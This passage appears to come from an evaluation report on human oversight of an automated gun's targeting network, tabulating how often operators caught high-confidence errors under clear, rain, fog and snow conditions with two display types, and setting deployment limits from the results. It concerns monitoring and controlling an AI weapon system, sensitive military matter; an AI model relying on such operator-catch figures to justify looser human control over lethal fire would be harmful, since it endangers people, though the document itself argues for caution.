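| Condition | High-confidence errors caught, full display | Same, basic screen | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
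| Clear night | 118 of 120 | 97 of 120 | Veto mode permitted during raids |
| Rain | 104 of 120 | 101 of 120 | Approval mode only |
| Fog | 61 of 120 | 74 of 120 | No automatic fire, basic screen |
| Snow | Not tested | Not tested | Gun locked |

An average could easily hide the result in the fog row. Over all three tested conditions, operators caught 79% of the errors with the full display and 76% with the basic screen, so a summary using only these averages would make the full display look better in every condition.

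The card should list the version numbers of both the gun's software and the display, and expire when either changes. Reordering the lines on the screen can change what operators notice, even if the network stays the same. A small change may need only a shorter repeat of the test, using new high-confidence errors because operators will remember the old ones.
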